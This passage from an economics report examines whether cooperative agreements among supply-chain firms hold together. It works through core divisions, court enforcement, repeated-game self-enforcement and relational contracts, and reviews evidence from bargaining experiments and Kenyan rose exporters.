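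A court could solve the problem by making a firm that breaks the agreement pay its partner 6 to cover the partner's loss. The firm would then earn 11 − 6 = 5, less than the 8 it earns by keeping its promise. Any damages above 3 would be enough. Damages of 6 still work if the partner can prove the breach more than half of the time.

Some deals involve no promise that a firm could later break. In the report's first example, the supplier and the retailer could exchange 4 units for 18 in cash on the spot. The retailer sells the units for 24 and keeps 6, and the supplier keeps 10 after production costs. This division is in the core. The exchange works if the retailer can inspect the goods at the handover and the supplier could sell them to someone else. If the supplier has made them specially for this retailer, it has already spent 8 on production, and the retailer can offer less than 18.

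### Which kinds of outside help the firms can do without

People who say that firms will cooperate "without outside intervention" may mean several things:

| Outside help | Does a non-empty core make it unnecessary? |
|---|---|
| A subsidy that holds the firms together | Yes, if the values include the cost of running the coalition and everything the firms could earn outside it |
| A regulator who makes firms join | Only if the values correctly predict how the other firms would respond to a departure, the firms choose a core division, and they trust one another to keep the agreement |
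| A mediator who helps the firms agree | No, because the core may contain many divisions and the firms still have to settle on one |
| A court that makes firms keep their promises | No, unless the deal leaves no promise to break or the firms have another reason to keep their word |

Even when courts enforce every agreement, some firms may stay out. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, study negotiations in which groups can leave and break up further but cannot merge again. Agreements bind within each group, and the groups compete with one another. For identical firms that compete on quantity, Ray and Vohra find that a coalition of all the firms cannot last if there are five to eight of them.

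The earlier example of quantity competition shows why. Each of k competing groups earns 64/(k + 1)², so five firms together earn 16, or 3.2 each. If one firm leaves, the other four form two pairs, because each firm earns 2 that way and would earn only 1.78 if all four stayed together. Neither pair then breaks up, because the other would break up too and each of the five firms would earn 1.78. The firm that left earns 4. Any of the five could do the same, so each would need at least 4 to stay. That adds up to 20, but together they earn only 16. If each firm instead expected the other four to separate completely, it would expect to earn only 1.78 by leaving, and an equal split would keep it in.

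Firms can also settle on a poor agreement when a better one is available. In *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025), each party proposes what it will do, and the proposals become binding once everyone confirms them. If each distributor expects the other never to agree to stock parts, neither gains by offering to stock them, and they may confirm an agreement that leaves them with 5 each. Gavan finds that letting groups change their proposals together sometimes restores efficiency but may also leave no equilibrium.

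### Dealing again next season

If the distributors expect to deal with each other every season, the prospect of losing a partner can enforce the agreement without a court. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 next season. It is lower if the firms are impatient or if their relationship might end. Suppose each distributor keeps the agreement until either one breaches it, then stops for good, a strategy called *grim trigger*.

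A firm that always keeps the agreement earns

8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ).

A firm that breaks it now earns 11 this season and 5 in every later season:

11 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 11 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 8 ≥ 11(1 − δ) + 5δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

Krishnan and Winter give the general condition x < πδ/(1 − δ), where x is the one-time gain from cheating, π is what cooperation adds to a firm's profit each period, and δ is the discount factor. Here x and π are both 3, so when δ is exactly one half, a firm earns the same whether it cheats or cooperates.

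An interest rate of 10 per cent per season reduces δ only to 0.91. But if there is also a 50 per cent chance each season that the firms will never deal again, δ falls to 0.45 and the agreement fails. If a firm takes two seasons to discover that its partner has cheated, the cheat gains 3 twice, and the agreement needs a δ of at least 0.71. Krishnan and Winter add that the condition is likely to fail when transactions are large and infrequent.

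Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Every firm cheating every season is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, because a firm that kept the agreement alone would only lose money.

The discount factor δ also affects which core divisions can last. If one distributor pays the other a fixed sum at the start of each season, a firm that receives x per season will keep the agreement only if (x − 5)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3. At a discount factor of 0.8, each firm must receive between 5.75 and 10.25 per season, and at 0.5 only the equal split satisfies the condition for both firms.

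Firms can widen the range of self-enforcing ways to divide the surplus by changing when they pay. *Implicit Contracts* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) finds that an agreement between a firm and its employees can be self-enforcing only if continuing it creates enough joint surplus. If it does, any division of the surplus can be achieved with a self-enforcing contract.

For example, suppose the distributors want to divide their profit so that firm 1 gets 11 and firm 2 gets 5, and the discount factor is one half. Firm 2 pays 6 to firm 1 at the start of each season. At the end, firm 1 pays firm 2 a bonus of 3 if firm 2 stocked the parts. Firm 2 would save 3 by not stocking them but lose the bonus. Firm 1 could gain 6 by stocking no parts and withholding the bonus, but it would then lose 6 in every later season, a loss worth 6 today. Each firm is therefore just willing to keep the agreement.

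Firms too impatient to keep the full agreement may be able to keep a smaller one. Suppose stocking only the fastest-selling parts costs each distributor 1 and earns its partner 3, so that each firm earns 7. A firm that cheats gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later season, so the agreement holds if the discount factor δ is at least one third. At δ = 0.4, the division (7, 7) is self-enforcing even though it lies outside the core, since the firms could earn 16 together. The division (8, 8), which is in the core, is not self-enforcing at that discount factor.

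### Relational contracts

A *relational contract* is an informal agreement that firms keep for the sake of future business. Firms often rely on one when they cannot write terms a court could enforce. Taylor and Plambeck (2007), in *Supply Chain Relationships and Contracts*, consider a firm developing a new product that needs a supplier to build capacity before the design is final. Since the firms cannot yet define the product, they cannot write an enforceable contract for its price or the supplier's capacity, but they can agree on both informally. Krishnan and Winter explain that such an agreement can work because the firms expect to do more business later, though the best terms are complicated when the buyer cannot fully monitor the supplier's investment.

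*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies the best self-enforcing contracts between a party that pays and a party that does the work. Such a contract can often have the same terms in every period, but self-enforcement limits how much pay the parties can promise. A buyer that owed a bonus larger than the value of all its future dealings with a supplier would do better to keep the money and lose the supplier. Halac (2012) examines the case where the parties do not know how much the relationship is worth, and so how large a promise they can believe.

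The limit matters more when the buyer cannot see the supplier's effort. Suppose a supplier can take extra care at a cost of 3, which raises the chance of a good batch from 40 to 90 per cent. A good batch is worth 12 more to the buyer than a bad one, so care adds 6 on average, a net gain of 3 per season. Suppose also that the buyer sets its regular price to keep this whole gain.

If the buyer can see whether the supplier takes care, a bonus of 3 is enough, and the buyer will pay it if the discount factor δ satisfies 3 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. If the buyer sees only the batch, care raises the chance of a bonus by 50 percentage points, so the bonus has to be 6, which the buyer will pay only if δ ≥ 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the agreement therefore works only if the buyer can see whether the supplier takes care.

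Levin shows that when effort is hidden, the best contract needs only two levels of pay, with a bonus if the agent's performance is above a cut-off and no bonus otherwise. When the agent's costs are hidden instead, the best contract may have the agent supply the same inefficient effort whatever its costs. The working-paper version of *Relational Incentive Contracts* also covers performance that the parties observe privately. In that case, the relationship may sometimes have to end even though neither party has cheated.

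Reputation can make cheating more costly. Plambeck and Taylor (2006), in *Partnership in a Dynamic Production System*, note that firms hesitate to act opportunistically if doing so could make it harder to find other partners. If a distributor that cheated also lost other business worth 3 per season, the agreement would hold with a discount factor as low as one third.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson 2021), almost all contracts rely on both external enforcement and self-enforcement. Court damages of only 1.5 would be too small to prevent a breach in a single season, but they would halve the gain from cheating and so lower the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation from one half to one third.

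Access to courts can also make an informal agreement harder to keep. Suppose that after a breach, the distributors could sign an enforceable contract that earned them 7 each. A firm that cheated would then lose only 1 in each later season instead of 3, so the informal agreement would hold only if the discount factor were at least three quarters.

### When firms can change course together

The calculations so far cover only departures by one firm at a time. In a *strong Nash equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, no firm or group of firms can gain by changing its choices while everyone else's stay the same. The distributors have no such equilibrium in a single season, because if both break the agreement, they would gain by switching together to keeping it, and if either keeps it, that firm would gain by breaking it.

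*Coalition-proof equilibrium*, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, is less strict. A joint change counts against an equilibrium only if no smaller group among those making the change would then want to depart from it. The distributors' joint switch to keeping the agreement does not count, because either of them would then break the agreement. Mutual breach is therefore a coalition-proof equilibrium, even though both distributors would be better off with the core division (8, 8).

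Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, model repeated dealings in which a group can deviate together by agreeing on what to do now, but cannot commit to what it will do later. Grim trigger then fails at every discount factor, because after a breach it requires both distributors to earn 5 per season when they could earn 8 by agreeing to forget the breach. If each firm expects them to do so, the threat does not deter it from cheating.

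A punishment is credible only if at least one firm would be unwilling to drop it. Suppose that after a breach, the firm that cheated stocks parts for one season while its partner stocks none. The cheat earns 2 that season and the partner earns 11, and then both return to earning 8. At a discount factor of one half, cheating gains 3 now and costs 6 next season, which is worth 3 today, so the agreement just holds. The partner has no reason to forgive the breach, because it would then earn 8 instead of 11. The cheat has no reason to refuse the punishment either, because refusing would save it 3 now but postpone the bad season, costing it 6 next season, which is again worth 3 today. A fine of 6 would punish the cheat equally without losing a season of cooperation.

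Ali and Liu also show that repeating a core outcome every period is stable at any discount factor, even if the players care only about the present. The distributors' example is consistent with this result because an outcome is in Ali and Liu's core only if no group can gain from any move it can make. If a distributor can break the agreement while its partner keeps it, (8, 8) is not in the core.

Repeated dealing can also sustain divisions outside the core. In one of Ali and Liu's examples, a buyer needs 10 units per season and values each at 1, and either of two suppliers can provide all 10 at no cost. The only core division gives the buyer the full value of 10. But at a discount factor of two thirds, the three firms can sustain a division that gives the buyer 4 and each supplier 3.

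They do so by agreeing on what happens if the buyer and one supplier cut out the other supplier. If the buyer takes 4 or more of the 10 that season, all three firms switch permanently to the core division. The participating supplier then gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, equivalent to 2 per season, so it would rather keep its 3. If the buyer takes less than 4, the firms carry on as before, and the buyer has lost money.

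The excluded supplier must know how much the buyer received. If payments are secret, the buyer can let the other supplier have the whole 10 for one season and then collect 10 itself in every later season. This arrangement is worth 3.33 per season to the supplier and 6.67 to the buyer, so both gain. Ali and Liu prove that with secret payments, only the core division can last.

### Agreements between sovereign states

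No court can compel sovereign states to join a climate treaty. Chander and Tulkens argue in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (2006) that a treaty based on a core division can still be stable. Their treaty sets each country's emissions and the payments between countries. They use the gamma assumption, under which the other countries act individually if one stays out.

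Chander and Tulkens defend this threat as farsighted. If the country that leaves has a lot of pollution to cut, or would have paid a large share of the costs, its departure causes a severe loss. The remaining countries then do better by threatening to separate, because the threat deters that country from leaving. Chander and Tulkens accept that the others may rationally carry on without a country that plays only a small part.

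The economist Scott Barrett objects that the threat is not credible. The example of the five competing firms supports this objection, since the four that remain after a departure would rather form two pairs than all separate. Eric Maskin reaches a similar conclusion in a model where a player can break off communication with the others. Chander and Tulkens reply that allowing this amounts to assuming the conclusion, and report that Maskin agrees the full coalition would form without that assumption.

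Even if the threat is credible, it only gives countries a reason to join. Chander and Tulkens distinguish staying out of a treaty from signing it and then failing to comply. In the distributors' example, the threat to end cooperation makes both firms sign, because they earn 8 with the agreement and 5 without it. But it cannot prevent a breach in a single season, because the cheating firm earns 11 before its partner can respond. Over many seasons the threat may deter cheating, but only if the firms are patient enough and would carry it out.

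The term "self-enforcement" has a clear use in the distributors' example, where the division (8, 8) is efficient and in the core, yet neither firm would keep to it in a single season. Chander and Tulkens doubt that the term adds anything precise to the ideas of efficiency and stability. They find parts of Barrett's definition unclear. Barrett defines a self-enforcing treaty as individually rational, collectively rational and fair.

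Chander and Tulkens's proposed division of the gains could make compliance harder. When one country pollutes and another suffers the damage, their formula pays the polluter exactly the cost of reducing its emissions, and the other country keeps the whole gain. The polluter is no better off than without the treaty, so it loses nothing if the treaty collapses. As with the suppliers' fixed fees, the timing of the payment affects only which side bears the risk of a breach.

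## What do experiments and real supply chains show?

Most papers on cooperative supply chains offer proofs and numerical examples, and few include data on firms. When they do, as with the airport perfume shops or the farmers who share a vehicle, the data usually supply costs for a model and do not show whether firms accepted a division and kept to it.

*Supply Chain Collaboration: A Game-Theoretic Approach to Profit Allocation* (Ponte, Fernández and colleagues, 2016) gives a typical example. A factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer earn 1,000 in total when they act separately and 1,500 when they all cooperate. The other three could earn 1,250 by cooperating without the distributor. If all four firms split the gain equally, those three receive 1,175, and if they split it in proportion to their earlier profits, the three receive 1,200. Both simple rules therefore give the three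 a reason to leave, since they would earn more without the distributor.

But Ponte and colleagues assumed the figure of 1,250, along with the values of all the other groups. If it were 1,170, about 6 per cent lower, both rules would give divisions in the core. Managers of a real chain would have to estimate this figure for three firms that may never have worked without the distributor.

### Coordinating contracts in the laboratory

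Researchers in a laboratory can set the costs and demand and watch what people choose. *Experimental Investigation of Supplier-Retailer Contracts* (Keser and Paleologo, 2004) studied the wholesale-price contract. Suppliers charged less than game theory predicts, and retailers ordered less. The chain was as efficient as predicted, but the two sides shared the profit more equally.

Katok and Wu (2009), in *Contracting in Supply Chains*, compared this contract with buy-back and revenue-sharing contracts. They had a computer play one side of each deal so that participants did not have to guess what another person would do. Wu (2013), in *The impact of repeated interactions on supply chain contracts*, points out that buy-back and revenue-sharing contracts are mathematically equivalent. For example, suppose a good sells for 10. Under a buy-back contract with a wholesale price of 7 and a refund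 of 4, the retailer gains 3 on each unit it sells and loses 3 on each unit left over. It gains and loses the same amounts under a revenue-sharing contract in which it pays the supplier 3 per unit at the start and 4 from each sale.

Katok and Wu found that both contracts made the chain more efficient than a wholesale price alone, but by less than theory predicts. The two contracts also did not generally perform equally well, although they are equivalent in theory.

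This matters for the core because v(N) assumes that the firms make the best choices. In the report's first example, the supplier and the retailer can earn 16 together, and the supplier can receive anything from 8 to 12. If the two firms earned only 15 in practice, the supplier could receive at most 11, because the retailer needs 4. If they earned less than 12, no division would give the supplier at least 8 and the retailer at least 4.

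### Stock sharing when the supplier can respond

Davis, Huang and Thomas (2022), in *Retailer Inventory Sharing in Two-Tier Supply Chains*, tested stock sharing with 207 university students. In each group of three, a manufacturer made a product for 5 and set a wholesale price, and two retailers sold it for 30. Each retailer's demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. Participants played 12 rounds, with new roles and partners each time, and earned about $25 on average.

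Some groups did not share stock. In others, the two retailers agreed on one joint order. In the rest, each retailer ordered for itself, and the software then moved leftover units to wherever customers were waiting. The receiving retailer paid a transfer price for each of these units, which either the manufacturer or the retailers had set beforehand. The average expected profits were as follows:

| Arrangement | Manufacturer, predicted | Manufacturer, observed | Each retailer, predicted | Each retailer, observed |
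|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 1,042 | 948 | 260 | 281 |
| Joint order | 1,242 | 998 | 207 | 285 |
| Separate orders, manufacturer sets transfer price | 1,434 | 1,098 | 199 | 332 |
| Separate orders, retailers set transfer price | 889 | 889 | 315 | 395 |

The pooling games have a weakness: they keep the wholesale price fixed. With joint orders, a manufacturer that knows the retailers are pooling is predicted to raise its price from 17.50 to 21.67, which would leave each retailer worse off than without the pool. In the experiment, manufacturers charged 16.94 without sharing and 19.15 for joint orders, and the retailers earned almost the same in both cases.

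Most surprisingly, when the manufacturer set the transfer price, retailers earned 18 per cent more than without sharing, although theory predicts that they will do worst under this arrangement. The manufacturer earned 16 per cent more. A high transfer price encourages retailers to order more, so in theory the manufacturer should set it at 30, the full retail price. But manufacturers chose 20.26 on average, and they also charged lower wholesale prices than predicted.

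Even so, the retailers and the manufacturer would disagree about who should set the transfer price. The retailers earned most when they set it themselves, but the manufacturer then earned less than it did without any sharing.

Davis and colleagues explain the low wholesale prices with a model of fairness in which a manufacturer cares about its own profit minus a fraction λ of the amount by which it out-earns a retailer. They estimate λ at about one third across all the arrangements. A manufacturer with that λ would give up one unit of its own profit if that raised the retailer's profit by at least two units. Retailers also dislike earning less than the manufacturer, but their estimated λ is only 0.09.

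When Davis and colleagues estimated the model separately for each arrangement, its wholesale prices came within 0.05 of the observed averages. They chose the values of λ to fit the same data, so this close match is only limited support for the model. Fairness also cannot explain the transfer prices, which they treat as random errors. Better support comes from a further experiment in which 84 participants used a revenue-sharing contract and departed from the predictions in the same ways.

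Another 57 participants played with the transfer price fixed at zero. Each retailer earned 338 instead of 395, partly because retailers stocked about 32 units when the best choice was about 36. In theory, fixing the price should have made no difference, because retailers would choose zero themselves. Retailers who had themselves agreed on a price close to zero ordered much closer to the best amount, so a rule may work less well when somebody else imposes it.

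The experiment does not test whether agreements need enforcement, because the software shared the stock and divided the revenue once the players had set their prices and orders. No retailer could keep its leftover units or refuse to pay for those it received.

### Three people dividing a sum

Bargaining experiments test the core more directly because the researchers choose the value of every coalition. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2025), in *Equal division among the few*, used a game with three identical players and an empty core. Over 86 per cent of the coalitions that formed were pairs. Players often proposed a coalition of all three in the early rounds, but others frequently rejected it. Members usually split the money equally, and did so more often as the game went on.

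In the 80/100 game, players who favour equal splits might leave someone out, because three firms would get 33.33 each but a pair would get 40 each. If a pair forms, the third firm gets nothing and the total falls from 100 to 80. An empty core leads us to expect this inefficiency, but the core does not predict how the pair will divide its 80.

Lu and Stancsics (2024) studied a game with one indispensable player and two others. The three create the most value together, but the indispensable player can also create some value with just one of the others. The players bargained over chat. The indispensable player's payoff rose with its bargaining power, but only when it could credibly threaten to exclude one of the others.

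The nucleolus has the same pattern. Suppose all three players can earn 100 together, and the indispensable player and either of the others can earn y as a pair. If y is at most 33.33, the nucleolus gives everyone an equal share. Above that, the indispensable player gets y and the others split the rest equally, so at y = 80 the division is 80, 10 and 10. Lu and Stancsics found much less inequality than the nucleolus predicts, and a large fraction of the outcomes were equal splits. At y = 80, an equal split is outside the core, because the indispensable player and either partner would receive 66.67 together but could earn 80 without the third player.

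People apply a similar idea of fairness when they divide money among others. In de Clippel and Rozen (2019), *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, impartial observers divided money among recipients. The worth of each group of recipients depended on its members' combined contributions. A mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well.

Such a mixture can be far from the core. In the earlier game where two retailers compete for a supplier's single unit, a division halfway between the equal split and the Shapley value gives the supplier 3 of the 6, but the only core division gives it all 6. But the observers had no stake in the outcome, so their choices show what people consider fair, not what a supplier in that position would accept.

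In *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) let three people negotiate freely over who would join and what each would receive. The *equal division core* is a less demanding version of the core that rules out a division only if some group could make all its members better off by splitting its value equally. In the 80/100 game, the core is empty, but (40, 40, 20) passes this test because the third firm can tempt a partner away only by offering it more than half of the 80.

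Shinoda and Funaki report in their subtitle that "the weakest coalition is ignored". If firms' negotiators behave the same way, a division of profit might last even though the pair of firms with the lowest value could do better by leaving.

### Rose exporters without a court

Firms have more reason to worry about broken promises than the participants in these experiments did. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay reported on interviews with 68 business people and lawyers in the United States. Firms usually agreed on what each would deliver, but often did not plan for one of them failing to perform. They seldom sued, and many settled disputes without referring to the contract, to protect their reputation and future business. They could still have gone to court, though, which may have influenced how they behaved.

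Kenyan rose exporters have much less access to legal help. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) explain in *The Value of Relationships* that a foreign buyer can refuse to pay by claiming that the roses arrived in poor condition, and neither side can prove what happened. Of the 74 producers they surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer. Fewer than a third of those contracts had any terms on quantity, quality or delivery dates.

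Exporters can avoid the problem by selling at the Dutch flower auctions. The auction house inspects and grades the roses, immediately takes the money from the buyer's account and deducts a commission. Many exporters still sell directly to foreign buyers, who offer steadier prices and orders in return for reliable deliveries.

The auction price shows how much a seller could gain by breaking its word. Suppose a seller has agreed to supply 100,000 roses in a week at 11 cents each, and the auction price rises to 18 cents. The seller could gain €7,000 by sending the roses to the auction. If it delivers them, the buyer could save €11,000 by refusing to pay. If both keep the agreement, future business must be worth at least €7,000 to the seller and €11,000 to the buyer, or €18,000 in total. In general, with a contract price w, an auction price p and a quantity q, the total is

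(p − w)q + wq = pq.

*The value of international business relationships*, in Microeconomic Insights, says that a relationship is only as valuable as "the largest temptation it can resist".

Macchiavello and Morjaria applied this method to customs records of every rose shipment from August 2004 to August 2008. For each relationship, they found the week in each season when the roses would have been worth most at auction, which was the week of Valentine's Day in about 40 per cent of cases. In the season before the 2008 violence, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its average weekly revenue. It was worth at least 2.7 times weekly revenue to the buyer and at least 1.6 times to the seller. These two minimums add up to more than 3.8, probably because the seller's value counts as zero where the contract price was above the auction price.

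If the fear of cheating limits trade, the two sides should agree on smaller deliveries when the auction price is unexpectedly high. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the auction price reduced the quantity delivered by 0.94 per cent, so the total temptation to cheat stayed about the same. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.7 per cent, but other versions of the calculation gave similar results. Raising the contract price would not have helped, because it would have reduced the seller's temptation to divert the roses but increased the buyer's temptation not to pay by the same amount.

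The estimated value of a relationship also grew with time, rising by about half when the number of past shipments doubled. The simplest theory of relational contracts predicts no such increase. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain it by adding the assumption that buyers gradually learn whether a seller is reliable.

### What exporters did during the violence

A disputed election in December 2007 led to ethnic violence in parts of Kenya the following month, just before the Valentine's Day peak. Of the 74 producers surveyed, 42 were in affected regions, and at the worst point these were missing half their workers on average. None of the producers had expected the violence. They could not supply all their customers, so they had to choose which ones to prioritize.

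In the affected regions, sales to the auctions fell by about 50 per cent, but deliveries to direct buyers fell by about 16 per cent. Most direct buyers were paying less than the auction price at the time, and they did not raise their prices in response to the violence. Sellers therefore gave up immediate profit to keep these customers. Some firms also set up camps for threatened workers or hired extra security. The share of workers lost was about 40 percentage points higher at firms that sold only at auction than at firms that sold only to direct buyers, after allowing for differences between firms.

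Deliveries were most reliable in relationships of intermediate age, with about 500 earlier shipments. This pattern did not appear in the regions without violence. In Macchiavello and Morjaria's model, a seller has little future business to protect with a new buyer. A buyer with long experience of a seller already trusts it and will not lose that trust because of one bad week. The seller therefore has most to gain from making an effort when the relationship is valuable but its reputation is not yet secure.

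Even so, 16 of the 94 relationships in the affected regions did not survive to the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021) found in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry* that larger firms and firms with direct buyers lost less production and fewer workers. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the rose study, the industry returned to its previous sales volumes the following season.

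The study supports the distinction between leaving a coalition and breaking a promise. A seller may earn more over the year from a direct buyer than from the auctions and still profit greatly by cheating in one week of February. A core calculation based on annual profits would leave out that temptation. The study also shows that firms can resist it without a court, but they have to trade less than they would with enforceable contracts. It covers agreements between two firms, so it doesn't show whether larger groups can remain stable in the same way.

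### Rivals that share trucks and fuel stations

Sharing between competitors has become a prominent topic in the British grocery trade. In June, the industry research organisation IGD published *Supply Chain of the Future* (Rothwell and Duriez, 2026). Rothwell (2026) writes in an article about the report that logistics firms can save little more by improving their own networks, and that half-empty vehicles and the cost of cutting emissions are pushing them towards shared infrastructure and formal alliances. Briggs (2026) reports in the trade publication Retail Times that, in IGD's view, retailers, manufacturers and logistics providers are already pooling capacity.

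According to Rothwell in Retail Gazette's *Grocery's next battle*, the French supermarket chain Carrefour bought gas-powered vehicles and had to pay for fuelling stations to serve them. It then opened the stations to competitors, which brought in revenue and helped other firms cut their emissions. This arrangement needs little trust if competitors pay when they fill up, because neither side has to rely on a later promise and competitors can go elsewhere whenever they like. Carrefour bears the risk that too few competitors will use the stations.

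Rothwell suggests that two firms in Britain with 30 electric trucks each could use each other's chargers. Neither has to pay the other if they do so equally, but they need a price if one firm's trucks charge at the other's depot more often. They also need a rule for busy times, when each firm would prefer to keep its chargers for its own trucks.

Rothwell says that only the firms with the largest networks now take part in such discussions. Small and medium-sized suppliers, which provide at least 60 per cent of a retailer's volume, do not. A core calculation limited to the participating firms would not show whether these suppliers would gain by joining.

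IGD's announcement and articles explain why firms want to share, but they do not report how partners divide the savings or whether any partners have left. They are therefore evidence of growing interest in cooperation, but not that the way partners divide the savings is stable.

Manufacturers sometimes organise stock sharing among their dealers. Davis and colleagues mention Caterpillar, John Deere and General Motors, whose systems help a dealer find spare stock without contacting the others one by one. Such a manufacturer can see who has stock and help settle the terms, but it is not neutral, since in the experiment the manufacturer earned more when it set the transfer price itself.

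### Testing a core prediction

For a direct test, researchers would need to know what each group of firms could earn by leaving and what it receives by staying. They could then check whether groups that could earn more by leaving are more likely to leave. They would also need cases where the core is empty, to see whether coalitions break up more often there.

Laboratory experiments can meet these conditions. *Unstructured Bargaining Experiment on Three-person Cooperative Games* (2020) describes a suitable design with ten superadditive games, half of which have a non-empty core. Participants can propose a pair as well as the full coalition, so the researchers do not assume that all three will cooperate. Adding a second stage, in which each person decides whether to hand over what they promised, could test whether a core division also needs enforcement. Only some groups would face a penalty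 for breaking their word.

In real supply chains, the first obstacle is that nobody can observe what firms would earn outside a coalition while they remain in it. Their accounts from before they joined may help, but prices and demand change. What smaller groups would earn is even harder to estimate, because most of them have never operated. A chain of four firms has ten possible groups of two or three. The firms themselves may know more than a researcher, but each gains in negotiations by exaggerating what it could earn elsewhere.

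Inferring the missing values from the firms' behaviour would make the theory untestable. If we assume that any group that stays could not do better by leaving, every surviving coalition will appear to have a core division. Firms may also stay because a long-term contract penalises leaving, so a researcher has to separate the effect of the division from the effect of the contract.

The rose trade avoids part of this problem because the auctions publish a price for the same goods. A researcher can see what a seller would have earned elsewhere in any week, whether or not it left. But Macchiavello and Morjaria could not observe what a buyer would earn with a different supplier, and they had to assume that the roses in each relationship would have fetched the normal auction price. Firms that share warehouses or delivery routes often have no comparable market, so a researcher would have to estimate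 the value of leaving from costs that the firms usually keep private.
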